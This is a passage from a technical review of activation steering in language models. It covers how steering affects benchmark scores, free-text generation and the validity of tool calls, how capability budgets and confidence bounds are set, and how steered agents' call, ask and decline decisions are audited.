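Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful of these tests in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They steered models towards five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, and tested 11 of their 14 models on the same 2,000 MMLU questions. They set the steering strength relative to the residual stream, measured on 10,000 web documents, so their scale corresponds to a signed version of η. At relative strengths up to 0.20, their main range, no model lost more than 2.25 points and nine of the 11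 lost less than one. When they steered more strongly, up to 0.40, one model lost 5.20 points and another lost 4.65.

The model that lost 5.20 points, Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, shows how the damage builds up:

| Relative strength | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change when the vector is subtracted | −0.95 | −2.15 | −3.45 | −5.20 |
| Change when the vector is added | +0.60 | +0.05 | −0.60 | −1.30 |

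Subtracting the vector made the loss grow almost in proportion to the strength. This is less favourable than the quadratic growth that the theory of steering strength predicts for loss on training data, because even weak steering already does harm. It also shows why testing steering in one direction is a poor guide to its effects in the other.

Yu and colleagues note that instruction-tuned models lost less than their base versions, and suggest that tuning makes a model's representations more redundant. But they chose the layer separately for each model, steering the tuned Qwen2.5-7B at layer 3 and its base version at layer 18, and the tuned Mistral at layer 11 and its base version at layer 31. In the only pair they steered at the same layer, Llama-3.1-8B at layer 14, the tuned model lost more than the base model at −0.40 (2.85 points against 0.65). The difference in layers could therefore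 explain much of the pattern.

The loss also depends on the kind of vector. Yu and colleagues also steered with a combination of the ten sparse-autoencoder features most similar to each moral vector. At a relative strength of 0.20, these combinations lowered the tuned Llama-3.1-8B's benchmark scores by up to 3.45 points, compared with at most 0.60 for the original vectors.

### Why these tests are easy to pass

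The losses are small partly because researchers kept the steering moderate, sometimes after seeing the damage from stronger steering. Panickssery and colleagues tried larger multipliers first, then limited the range after evaluations by GPT-4 and human readers both showed that the text got worse. Yu and colleagues set their limit at a relative strength of 0.20 because it was the largest that preserved MMLU scores, so their finding that the main range preserves those scores is partly a result of how they chose the range. Knowing that such a range exists is still useful, but an engineer who needs a relative strength of 0.40 to get the target effect can't rely on that result.

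The scoring is also forgiving. Yu and colleagues run the model once on each question and take whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D scores highest as its answer, so the model never writes any text. Suppose the right answer is A, and steering changes the next-token scores as follows.

| Next token | A | B | C | D | "Oh" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without steering | 12 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Score with steering | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

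The test counts both rows as correct, because A scores higher than the other three letters in each. But a difference of 8 in these scores makes "Oh" about 3,000 times as likely as A, so the steered model would almost never begin its reply with an answer letter. If it were writing a tool call, the parser would receive "Oh" instead of a brace.

This kind of scoring also limits how low a score can fall. A model steered so strongly that its next-token scores no longer depend on the question would pick the same letter every time and be right about a quarter of the time. Soo and colleagues evidently used stricter scoring, since their MMLU scores approached zero.

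Steering has very little opportunity to do damage in a test like this. Yu and colleagues add the vector only at the last position of the prompt, so the model reads the whole question without steering and the vector affects only one prediction. An agent steered at every token may write hundreds of tokens before its first tool call, each depending on the steered tokens before it.

### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

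Raj sets a capability budget, the largest acceptable loss on named benchmarks, before choosing the steering strength. This avoids the temptation to accept whatever loss turns up when an engineer runs the benchmarks afterwards. The study compares budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.

It covers four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj steers each model both up and down on the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues used, which makes 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. The budget applies to each of three protected benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene).

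Raj uses separate examples to choose settings and to confirm them. For sycophancy, 900 examples are used to build the vector, 300 to choose the layer and strength, and 300 for the final test. For corrigibility, the numbers are only 204, 68 and 68. MMLU and HellaSwag each provide 1,500 questions for choosing the strength and another 1,500 for the final test, while ARC-Challenge provides 1,418 for choosing the strength and 1,172 for the final test.

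Raj has already chosen the layer based on behaviour alone, and now measures behaviour and all three benchmarks at each strength on the grid. Among the strengths that stay within the budget on every benchmark, Raj chooses the one with the largest target effect. If none of them helps, Raj chooses zero, which leaves the model unsteered. Raj then freezes the layer, vector and strength, which together form the operating point, and runs the final test. If the operating point fails, Raj does not choose another.

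An operating point survives if the final test supports both the target effect and the budget.

| Budget | Combinations left unsteered | Steered combinations | Survived the final test | Survivors as a share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 | 16% |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 | 71% |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 | 77% |

On new data, the steered settings kept their target effect more often than they stayed within the budget. Of the 24 settings under the 1-point budget, 23 kept the effect but only nine stayed within the budget. Under the 3-point budget, 48 of 55 kept the effect and 44 stayed within the budget. The average gain was almost the same on the data used for choosing settings (0.125) as in the final test (0.124), so there was little sign that Raj had overfitted the behaviour data.

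Results also varied by model, but the ranking changed with the budget. Under the 1-point budget, Mistral did best, with four of its five settings surviving, while none of Llama 2's three survived. Under the 3-point budget, Mistral did worst, with eight of 14 surviving, and Qwen2.5 did best, with 12 of 14. These counts are too small to show that one model tolerates steering better than another.

In Llama 3.1, MMLU was often the benchmark that came closest to exceeding the budget, but in the other three models it was frequently HellaSwag. Protecting only MMLU would therefore often have left out the benchmark closest to the limit. HellaSwag may be more sensitive because Raj scores it by comparing the average log-probability of the tokens in each ending, so the score depends on a whole passage instead of one letter.

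### What a 1-point budget tests

To count a setting as within the budget, Raj requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in score from the unsteered model to be above −1 point on each benchmark. This is stricter than comparing the two averages, because a setting with an average loss of less than one point can still fail if the estimate is too uncertain.

Suppose steering turns 60 right answers wrong and 51 wrong answers right, out of 1,500. The score falls by 9 answers, or 0.6 points. If b answers get worse and c get better out of n, the standard error of the change is approximately

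√(b + c) / n

which here is √111 / 1,500, or 0.70 percentage points. The lower end of the interval is 1.96 standard errors below the measured change:

−0.6 − 1.96 × 0.70 ≈ −2.0

The setting therefore fails a 1-point budget and passes a 3-point budget, although the measured loss is only 0.6. Raj instead finds the bound with the bootstrap, which draws 10,000 random resamples of the questions and measures how much the change varies between them. It should give nearly the same bound in a case like this. Both methods should compare the steered and unsteered answers question by question, since most answers don't change and so add no uncertainty.

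The number of questions can decide whether a setting passes. If the same proportions of answers got worse and better in a larger test, the lower bound would rise:

| Number of questions | Measured change | Lower bound | Within a 1-point budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | −0.6 | −2.0 | No |
| 6,000 | −0.6 | −1.3 | No |
| 24,000 | −0.6 | −0.9 | Yes |

Steering that does no harm on average can still fail this test. For example, a setting might change 3% of answers on each benchmark, with as many improving as getting worse over an unlimited supply of questions. With 1,500 questions per benchmark, the lower bound stays above −1 point only if the measured change is no lower than about −0.12 points. That happens about 61% of the time on one benchmark, and only about 23% of the time on all three. If the allowed loss were 3 points, the same setting would almost always pass.

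So the 15 settings that failed under Raj's 1-point budget didn't necessarily lose more than a point. Raj notes that the low survival rate may partly reflect conservative bounds. The improvement from 9 of 24 to 40 of 55 is also partly statistical, because a 3-point budget leaves much more room for sampling error.

The selection step also makes failure in the final test more likely. Raj's rule picks the strength with the largest effect among those that pass, which tends to be close to the limit, and some of those strengths will have passed by luck. The final test needs separate questions to remove that luck. Meeting the limit only on the questions used to choose a setting is weak evidence that the setting will meet it on others.

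The confidence bound is still necessary. Without it, almost any setting would look safe on a small test, because a measured change near zero would be compatible with a wide range of losses. If an application can't tolerate a loss of more than one point, the engineer needs many more questions than Raj used, or a setting that changes very few answers.

### What the protected benchmarks missed

Raj also ran the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on tests that had not been used to choose them. One was GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that the model solves in writing. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the budget.

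The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so each question is worth 1.6 points and the average loss of 10.24 points is between six and seven questions. The confidence interval indicated a decrease in 14 of the 56 conditions and included zero in the other 42. A test this small can easily miss a ten-point loss in a single condition. For example, if steering made ten correct answers wrong and three wrong answers correct, the measured loss would be 11 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

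Averaging over the 56 conditions reduces noise less than averaging 56 independent comparisons would, because all the conditions use the same 64 questions and the 14 conditions for each model share one unsteered score. If a model did unusually well on those questions without steering, all 14 of its comparisons would show too large a loss. The average also includes settings that later failed the final test on the protected benchmarks. The true loss for settings that passed may be smaller than ten points, but a drop this large is unlikely to be entirely noise.

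Steering may lower scores more on written maths than on multiple choice, because errors compound over the steps of a solution, as they do over the tokens of a tool call. If a solution takes eight steps, a drop in accuracy per step from 97% to 95.3% lowers the share of problems solved from 78% to 68%, even though the drop per step would be within a 3-point limit.

Raj's second additional test measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using 32,768 predicted tokens per model. Steering raised perplexity by 6.63% on average, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 6%. Steering therefore measurably worsened prediction at strengths that had passed a check on three benchmarks, though an average over prose is weak evidence about tool calls.

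When Raj let the models write freely, some responses hit the token limit without ending, which was the most serious failure for an agent. For sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, each model answered 24 prompts three times, once steered down, once unsteered and once steered up. That gave 288 sets of three responses. Raj reran any response that reached 2,056 tokens, this time with a limit of 4,096. In 12 of the 288 sets, a response still hadn't ended.

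All 12 came from Llama 3.1, in just two conditions, so the overall rate of about 4% (12 in 288) understates the problem in those conditions. When Raj steered the model away from refusal, seven of 24 responses never ended, and when Raj steered it towards hallucination, five of 24 never ended. An engineer who deployed the first setting would have had an agent that got stuck on more than a quarter of such prompts, even though the selection process was designed to protect the model's capabilities. Raj excluded the 12 sets before measuring behaviour, so the behaviour scores cover only prompts on which all three responses ended.

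The benefits of steering were also smaller in free text. Raj had measured the target effect by comparing the probabilities of two answers, which is as lenient as the benchmark scoring. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the behaviour in the written responses from 0 to 4 without being told which ones came from a steered model.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
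| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusals, and steering away from hallucination increased hallucination. Raj didn't check the grades against human ones, so small differences may mean little. But the engineer's setting for hallucination would apparently have reduced the model's capability while making hallucination slightly worse.

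Raj argues that a budget applies only to the benchmarks it names. These results support that and suggest which benchmarks to name. For an agent, the protected set should include at least one task in which the model writes a long answer and has to stop by itself, with enough questions to detect a loss of the size that matters. Outputs that never end should count as failures, and results should be reported separately for each condition so that the average doesn't hide a serious failure in one of them.

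### Predicting side effects before steering

Running every candidate setting on several benchmarks takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict the losses from the vectors themselves. The simplest predictor is relative strength, η. Across Raj's 56 conditions, its rank correlation with the worsening of predictions on WikiText-2 was 0.819, where 1 means the two always rise together. Its correlation with the loss on GSM8K was 0.572, and about 0.5 within individual models. High relative strength is therefore a reasonable warning of general damage, but it doesn't reliably predict which settings will hurt arithmetic.

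Another idea is that steering might also change other behaviours whose vectors point the same way as the steering vector. Raj tested this with the seven behaviours at a fixed relative strength of 0.20, steering with one vector and measuring another behaviour, for 1,176 measurements in all. The rank correlation between the vectors' cosine similarity and the change was 0.290, so similarity weakly predicted whether the other behaviour would rise or fall. Ignoring signs, the correlation was 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero, so similarity didn't predict the size of the side effect.

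In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale, using 67 behaviours, from explaining in depth to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They could reliably steer between 47 and 52 of the behaviours in each model. For each of those, they found the range of strengths over which the text stayed intact, generated responses to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, and had another model grade every response on all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 responses per model.

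Side effects were common even though the text remained intact. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering with random directions changed the grades by only about 0.007. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Steering made the model either more elaborate, so that it explained more and took more initiative, or more terse. An engineer could check for this pattern early, since an agent that explains too much or stops too soon may fail tasks whatever behaviour the vector was meant to change.

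Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. One reason is that the similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. In each of those pairs, cosine similarity must predict the wrong sign for one of the two effects.

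A common safety check is to confirm that a steering vector has low cosine similarity with the refusal direction. However, Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity does not guarantee that steering won't affect refusals.

Their own method uses unsteered text to learn how a change at the steered layer carries through to a layer four or five further on. At that later layer, they apply a probe, a simple detector that reads the other behaviour from the activations. The method represents the steered behaviour by its vector and the affected one by its probe, so swapping the two behaviours gives a different prediction. This lets it handle asymmetric effects. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged. The size of an effect depended mainly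 on which behaviour was affected, and much less on which one they steered.

This method is wrong in between a fifth and a third of the cases it flags, so it can help decide what to test first but can't replace testing. Ong and colleagues also used it to forecast graded behaviours, such as depth of explanation, not benchmark scores. The method needs only a probe for whatever might be affected, so someone could in principle build one for correct arithmetic or a well-formed tool call. It is unclear whether such a probe would predict real losses, because a model can appear just as thorough while its answers get worse.

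## Testing whether tool calls parse and run

An engineer can test directly whether steering breaks tool calls by having the steered model write several hundred of them and running each one through the agent's own harness. The engineer repeats this at every strength in the sweep, including zero, with the same tools and sampling settings. The unsteered run provides a baseline, because unsteered models get calls wrong too. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four unsteered models on a standard function-calling benchmark. Between 4 and 45 of each model's 500 outputs contained no tool name that the paper's parser could find.

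### What to log

A single pass or fail for each call hides the kind of damage. A useful log has five entries per turn:

1. Did the model attempt a call?
2. Does the attempt parse?
3. Does it name a tool on the list?
4. Does it give the required arguments in the right types?
5. Did the tool run and return a result without an error?

A schema-valid call passes both the third and fourth checks, but scoring the two separately shows whether the model is calling tools that don't exist or misusing real ones.

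The first entry is the hardest to define. If the harness counts only the calls that its parser accepts, a call missing its last brace is counted as an ordinary chat reply. The model then appears to make fewer calls when it is actually writing broken ones. Some formats make attempts easy to detect. Every call in Qwen3 opens with the same special token, and Chen and colleagues count any response that contains it. A rule can also overcount. The benchmark parser that Wu and colleagues used falls back on searching the whole output for a tool's name, and they note that it can count a mention in plain prose as a call.

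Tests should record whether each output ended on its own or hit the token limit, so that truncated outputs can be labelled separately from broken calls. Wu and colleagues chose not to report how many steered outputs were malformed, because they stopped generation after a fixed number of tokens, which cut some outputs off in the middle of the JSON.

Schema checks vary in strictness. *Diagnosing with Insights* also treats incompatible combinations of arguments as invalid. For example, a return date on a one-way ticket would be invalid, though code that checks each argument separately would accept it.

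Testing execution requires a record of both what the model wrote and what the tool received, because the two can differ. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) traces a command through five stages between the model and the program that runs it, any of which can change the command. Suppose the model writes `grep '$5' prices.txt` to find every line with a price of five dollars. If the harness wraps this in double quotes and passes it to another shell, the shell replaces `$5` with an empty string, and the search returns every line in the file. If only the results were logged, this would be recorded as the steered model's error, even though the command it wrote was correct.

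Automatic repairs can hide damage from steering. If the harness retries failed calls or uses constrained decoding, the engineer should log the output before any repair, or at least run the unsteered model with the same repairs.

### Too few calls and broken calls

A steered model that stops calling tools writes no broken calls, so a low count of broken calls can mean either that the calls are sound or that there are hardly any. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports this problem in unsteered models. The study inserted a wrong argument into the first tool call of each run to see how far the error would spread. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, executed no call in 95 of 175 runs, and in 79 runs it made at least one call that failed the schema check. Only one run executed a call without any schema failure. The three counts add up to 175, which suggests that the groups don't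 overlap and that missing calls and broken calls were separate problems of similar size. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 runs. The inserted errors had almost no effect on either model's answers, but the paper rightly does not call this robustness, since an error can't spread through a call that never runs.

The rate of broken calls depends heavily on the denominator. Take an invented test of 1,000 turns at three settings:

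| | Unsteered | Steered towards calls | Steered away from calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted calls | 100 | 900 | 10 |
| Broken calls | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Broken, as a share of all turns | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Broken, as a share of attempted calls | 2% | 2% | 20% |

Steering towards tool calls makes the share of turns with a broken call nine times higher, but doesn't change the share of attempted calls that are broken. Steering away from calls doesn't change the share of turns with a broken call, but makes the share of attempted calls that are broken ten times higher. The share of attempted calls is the better measure of whether steering damages the model's ability to write a call, while the share of turns shows how often a user would run into a broken one. If a paper reports a percentage without its denominator, readers can't tell which of the two it measures.

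The share of attempted calls that parse and run is measured on different prompts for the steered and unsteered models. When steering raises the number of calls from 100 to 900, most of the new calls come from prompts where the unsteered model would not have called a tool, and those prompts may need longer or more unusual arguments. Comparing the two models only on prompts where both attempted a call removes this difference.

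*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate denominator for each kind of failure. It counts unnecessary calls among prompts that no offered tool can help with, missed calls among prompts that require an available tool, and wrong arguments among calls that parse. Steering Qwen3-14B away from calls cut the rate of calls to nonexistent tools from 42.0% to 2.3% on prompts that offered no tools, but it also cut correct calls from 76.7% to 58.1% on prompts that needed one. An overall call rate would hide this loss. Steering along a matched random direction lowered correct calls to 69.8%, so some of the loss may come from disturbing the activations at all, rather than from steering away from calls.

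The rate of wrong arguments is calculated only over calls that parse, so steering could stop many calls from parsing and leave the rate unchanged. It is informative only alongside the number of calls that parsed.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, also test separately whether a model starts a call and whether the call is valid. They steered Qwen2.5-1.5B towards calls when a detector indicated that a tool was needed and away from them otherwise. The model's F1 score, which falls with both missed and unnecessary calls, rose from 0.18 to 0.50. They then checked the calls' format, tool and arguments, and reported that format and arguments were largely preserved.

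Measuring only the number of calls and the final accuracy can leave the cause of a loss unclear. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), Chen, Siu and colleagues steered models away from tools at the marker that opens each section of the output, where the model either continues reasoning or calls a tool. They tested the models on maths problems and on questions that require up-to-date information.

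| Model and task | Calls per question, unsteered | Calls, steered | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.93 | 0.35 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-Small, maths | 1.55 | 0.13 | 76.0 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, up-to-date information | 2.05 | 1.50 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo, up-to-date information | 1.19 | 1.20 | 59.0 | 47.0 |

The study attributes the larger losses on up-to-date questions to the model no longer making calls it needed. That explanation fits Llama, but Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points while making as many calls as before. Steering may have moved its calls to the wrong questions, worsened its search queries, broken some calls or made the model worse at using the results. Parse and execution rates would have narrowed down the possible causes.

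### Turning the call rate up

The tunable call-rate study by Chen and colleagues gives the best evidence on whether tool calls remain valid when steering is applied at every token. They measured how likely the model was to call a tool by the probability that its reply would begin with the token that opens a call. Within each type of question, they took the 10% with the highest probability and the 10% with the lowest, then subtracted the low group's average activations from the high group's to get the steering vector. They added this vector at layer 22 of Qwen3-4B, at every token position.

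The test used three environments, each with 200 questions and one tool: web search for obscure facts, a calculator for arithmetic, and Python for sorting words and working out dates. As α rose from −2 to 3, the call rate rose from near zero to between 0.79 and 1.0, depending on the environment. The calls stayed well-formed, by the study's definition, until α reached 3, when the model began to produce malformed calls in the environment where it used tools most at baseline.

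Chen and colleagues don't report the percentage of malformed calls in any environment, so we know roughly where the damage starts in this model, but not whether it affected one call in a hundred or one in three. The abstract describes the call rate as rising above 90% "while keeping calls well-formed" and omits the exception at α = 3.

The failure may occur because the vector keeps acting after the call has begun. It was built to make the model open a call, and at high strength it may still push in that direction when the model should be writing an argument or a closing brace. There is also little reason to steer that hard. When α varied from −4 to 4, about 80% of the total change in the log-probability of opening a call occurred between −2 and 2.

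They also define a malformed call narrowly, as one that names no recognised tool. A call with the right name but a missing argument would count as well-formed. A call without its last brace might too, if the code could still read the name. The three tools take only one text argument each, so there are few ways to violate their schemas.

The same procedure caused trouble at lower strengths in other models. At α = 2, four of the five models called a tool on every question. But in Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b, the share of responses with any call exceeded the combined shares for the three real tools at large positive strengths, because some calls had invalid or unrecognised tool names. The sweep for these models stopped at α = 2, where Qwen3-4B's calls were still valid, so Qwen3-4B's safe range doesn't apply to them. The third entry in the log matters because a 100% call rate can include calls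 to tools that don't exist.

There is good indirect evidence that moderate steering leaves most calls usable. With live search, steering nearly doubled Qwen3-4B's accuracy on obscure facts, which is hard to explain unless many of the searches ran and returned something helpful. The model also kept choosing suitable tools when it had all three. At α = 2, it used the calculator for 99% of its calls on arithmetic problems and Python for 90% of its calls on string and date questions.

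There is less evidence on more complicated tools. Chen and colleagues applied the vector to six tools that weren't used to build it, including one for sending e-mail that requires a recipient, a subject and a body. For these they measured only how far α = −2 lowered the probability of opening a call, not whether a model steered the other way could write an e-mail call with all three arguments. They also had to bypass the reasoning of models that reason before they act, so the results may not hold for an agent that reasons at length before each call.

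### Switching from one tool to another

Wu and colleagues used steering to change which tool the model calls, not whether it calls one. They listed 15 tools in the prompt and made a vector for each by averaging the activations at the last prompt token over two example requests. To make the model call the translator for a weather request, they subtracted the weather vector from the translation vector, multiplied the difference by 0.7 and added it once, at the last layer and the last prompt token. The prompt ended with the start of a JSON call, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the model didn't have to decide to make a call or begin one correctly.

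Wu and colleagues tested steering on eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using requests they had not used to build the vectors. Steering switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools. Without steering, the models named the intended tool in at most 1% of pairs. In the three models they examined most closely, random vectors of the same length switched the call in at most three of the 210 pairs.

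As the steering strength increased, the activations moved smoothly from one tool's vector towards the other's, but the tool name in the call changed in a single step. In a separate sweep over 20 pairs, Gemma 3 4B switched tools on none of them at α = 0.5 and on 95% at α = 0.7, so a sweep that stopped at 0.5 would have found no effect.

Steering could not make the models switch between some tools with similar meanings. None of the three models switched from `send_email` to `send_message` in four trials each. The vectors for the two tools are nearly parallel, so the difference between them is small and probably contains little information that distinguishes the tools.

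An earlier version of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reported much higher switching rates, of 93% to 100% for models of this size. The drop comes mainly from stricter scoring. Four of the 15 tools have names that begin with `get`, and a rule that checks only the first token treats them as the same tool. If steering pushes a weather request towards `get_news` but the model still calls `get_weather`, the rule records a success. Scoring the newer results by the first token gives 81% to 100%. The gap between first-token and full-name scoring was wider on real tools from ToolBench, where Gemma 3 4B hit the target in all 30 pairs by the first token and in 37% by the full name.

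The earlier version also claimed that after a switch, the arguments match the new tool's schema, so "flipping the name is enough". The newer version tests this on 30 pairs and includes a control in which the researchers typed the new tool's name into the prompt instead of steering.

| Share of calls whose arguments fit the schema | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, no steering | 87% | 60% | 90% |
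| New tool, name typed into the prompt | 70% | 27% | 53% |
| New tool, reached by steering | 70% | 23% | 43% |

In Qwen, only about a quarter of the steered calls fitted the schema, but the results were nearly as bad in the control, where the researchers typed the tool's name instead. In Llama, the gap disappears among the pairs where steering did switch the tool. The vector itself therefore did little additional harm. The calls failed mostly because the model had to fit a request to a tool that wasn't meant for that request. Without the control, all of the loss would have looked like damage from steering.

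Some steered calls pass every check on their text and still can't do the task. Asked to translate "hello" into French and steered from the translator to the calculator, Gemma 3 4B filled in the calculator's argument like this:

```json
"expr": "translate('hello', 'fr')"
```

The calculator exists, and its one argument is a piece of text, as the schema requires. But an ordinary calculator has no function called `translate` and would return an error, which only the fifth entry in the log would record. When the model was steered to the music player, the same request produced the song title "hello". When it was steered to the stock lookup, a request to set an alarm for 7am produced the ticker for Apple. Both calls would probably run without an error, so finding the mistake requires a test of whether the action was right for the task.

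### Steering one token or all of them

The tool-vector results can't show whether steering corrupts a call's syntax, because Wu and colleagues added the vector at the last layer and the last prompt token. An edit there changes only the scores for the next token, which here is the first piece of the tool's name. The unsteered model writes everything after that, including the quotation marks and braces. When the software always picks the most likely token, two vectors that lead to the same first token therefore produce exactly the same call.

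Steering a middle layer at a single token can also affect later tokens through attention, and steering at every token directly affects the whole tool call.

| Study | Where the vector acts | What the results bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Tunable call rates | Every position, one middle-to-late layer | Whether calls survive constant steering |
| Heading-specific steering | The marker that opens each section | How many calls the model makes |
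| *ASA* | The last prompt token, once, a middle layer | Whether the model starts a call when it should |
| Tool vectors | The last prompt token, once, the last layer | Which tool it names, and how it completes the call |

The tunable call-rate study is therefore the main evidence for someone who plans to add a vector at every token. The tool-vector results are evidence about what happens after the model writes a wrong tool name.

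Another limitation is that all four studies use vectors that target tool use. None tests how a vector for caution or flattery affects tool calls, which an engineer needs to know to make an agent more cautious or less flattering. A tool-use vector may well protect the call format because the examples used to build it include the model's own preparation for writing a call, an advantage that a vector for an unrelated behaviour lacks.

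The choice of steering direction can matter. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three older chat models with a vector for JSON formatting and tested each on 100 prompts that asked for JSON. The share of outputs that a program could load as JSON rose from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B, from 63% to 69% in Llama 3 8B and from 69% to 81% in Gemma 7B. Each gain is small enough to be uncertain on 100 prompts, but the share rose in all three models. Steering for valid syntax can evidently improve it, although the same vectors also made the models easier to talk into giving harmful answers. Loading as JSON is only the second of the five checks, and the prompts didn't involve tools.

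### How many calls to test

Suppose an engineer tests 300 steered calls and all of them pass. The true failure rate could still be about 1%. If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For n = 300 this gives 1.0%. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls without a single failure. A few failures raise the limit:

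| Failures in 300 calls | Measured rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

Whether 1% is acceptable depends partly on how many calls an episode contains, since the failures accumulate.

Here n is the number of attempted calls, not turns. If the model calls a tool in 10% of 300 turns, the test contains 30 calls, and even if all of them are clean, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. Testing a steering strength that suppresses calls therefore takes more prompts than testing one that encourages them.

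By this rule, the tunable call-rate study's finding that calls stayed well-formed is weaker than it sounds. With 200 questions per environment, even zero failures at one strength would be compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. The unsteered baseline is even less certain, because unsteered Qwen3-4B called a tool on only 7% of the 600 questions (about 42 calls) when all three tools were available. Zero failures in those calls would leave an upper limit of about 7% on the failure rate.

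Detecting a change in the failure rate takes more data than setting a limit on it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, an engineer needs about 2,300 calls each from the unsteered and steered models. With 300 calls each, the expected counts are three and six failures, a difference that could easily occur by chance.

The formula also assumes that the calls are independent, but test sets often reuse the same few requests and tools. The tool-vector study used each request and each target tool in 14 of its 210 pairs. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of 49% to 63% for Gemma 3 4B's switching rate. Allowing for the repetition widens the interval to 35% to 77%, mostly because the four tools beginning with `get` tend to fail together. Broken calls may cluster too, for example in the tools with the most arguments. A test should therefore cover many different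 requests and report the failure rate for each tool, since 300 clean calls to a search tool with one text argument are weak evidence about an e-mail tool with three arguments.

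## Testing whether a valid call is the right action

Steering can worsen an agent's decisions even when every tool call it makes is valid. At each turn, the agent can call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer from what it already knows, or decline because none of its tools would help. If steering makes it ask when it should have called a tool, there is no call to check, so the parse rate stays the same. Steering can also make it call a tool when it should have declined, and that call may still be valid.

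A model that leaves the wrong option necessarily chooses the right one if there are only two, but with four it may choose another wrong one. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that can search for flights. In all three cases below, the agent runs a search before steering and asks the user a question after it.

| Request | Right action | Result of the change |
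|---|---|---|
| A flight, with no departure city given | Ask | A mistake becomes a correct decision |
| The status of a flight, which the tool can't look up | Decline | One mistake replaces another |
| A flight, with every detail given | Call | A correct decision becomes a mistake |

The agent makes one correct decision in three both before and after steering, so its accuracy doesn't change, and it writes no invalid calls. An engineer has to compare the decisions one by one to find the damage.

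### The SAKIKO audit

Li and Li built an auditing procedure called SAKIKO to make that comparison. They used When2Call, a benchmark of 3,652 requests. Each request comes with a list of tools (sometimes empty) and four candidate replies, one for each action (call, ask, decline or answer directly). Answering directly is never the right action. They kept 548 requests for the final test.

The procedure first sorts the unsteered model's mistakes by direction, such as "should have declined, but called". For each common kind of mistake, it trains a detector, a small linear classifier that reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. If the detector fires, the model processes the request again with a steering vector for that mistake added at every position. Otherwise, the original decision stands.

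Li and Li steered seven models. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B while developing the method. For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B, they fixed the vectors, thresholds and strengths before opening the test data, and targeted only calls that should have been refusals.

In each of these last three models, they compared the steering vector with 59 random directions of the same length, applied through the same detector. The direction clearly mattered in all three. In Qwen3-8B, the steering vector changed 38 mistakes to the right action, while no random direction changed more than eight. In Qwen3-4B, it changed 37, and no random direction changed more than two. In Gemma-2-9B, it changed 17, and the random directions changed none.

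The controls for the first four models were smaller, and two of the models failed them. In Llama-3.1-8B, as many as five of 20 random directions did as well as the steering vector. In Mistral-7B, the vector added 12 correct decisions overall, while random directions added an average of 29. Random steering could raise the score partly because these models made so many mistakes without steering. Phi-3.5, for example, got only 264 of the 548 requests right.

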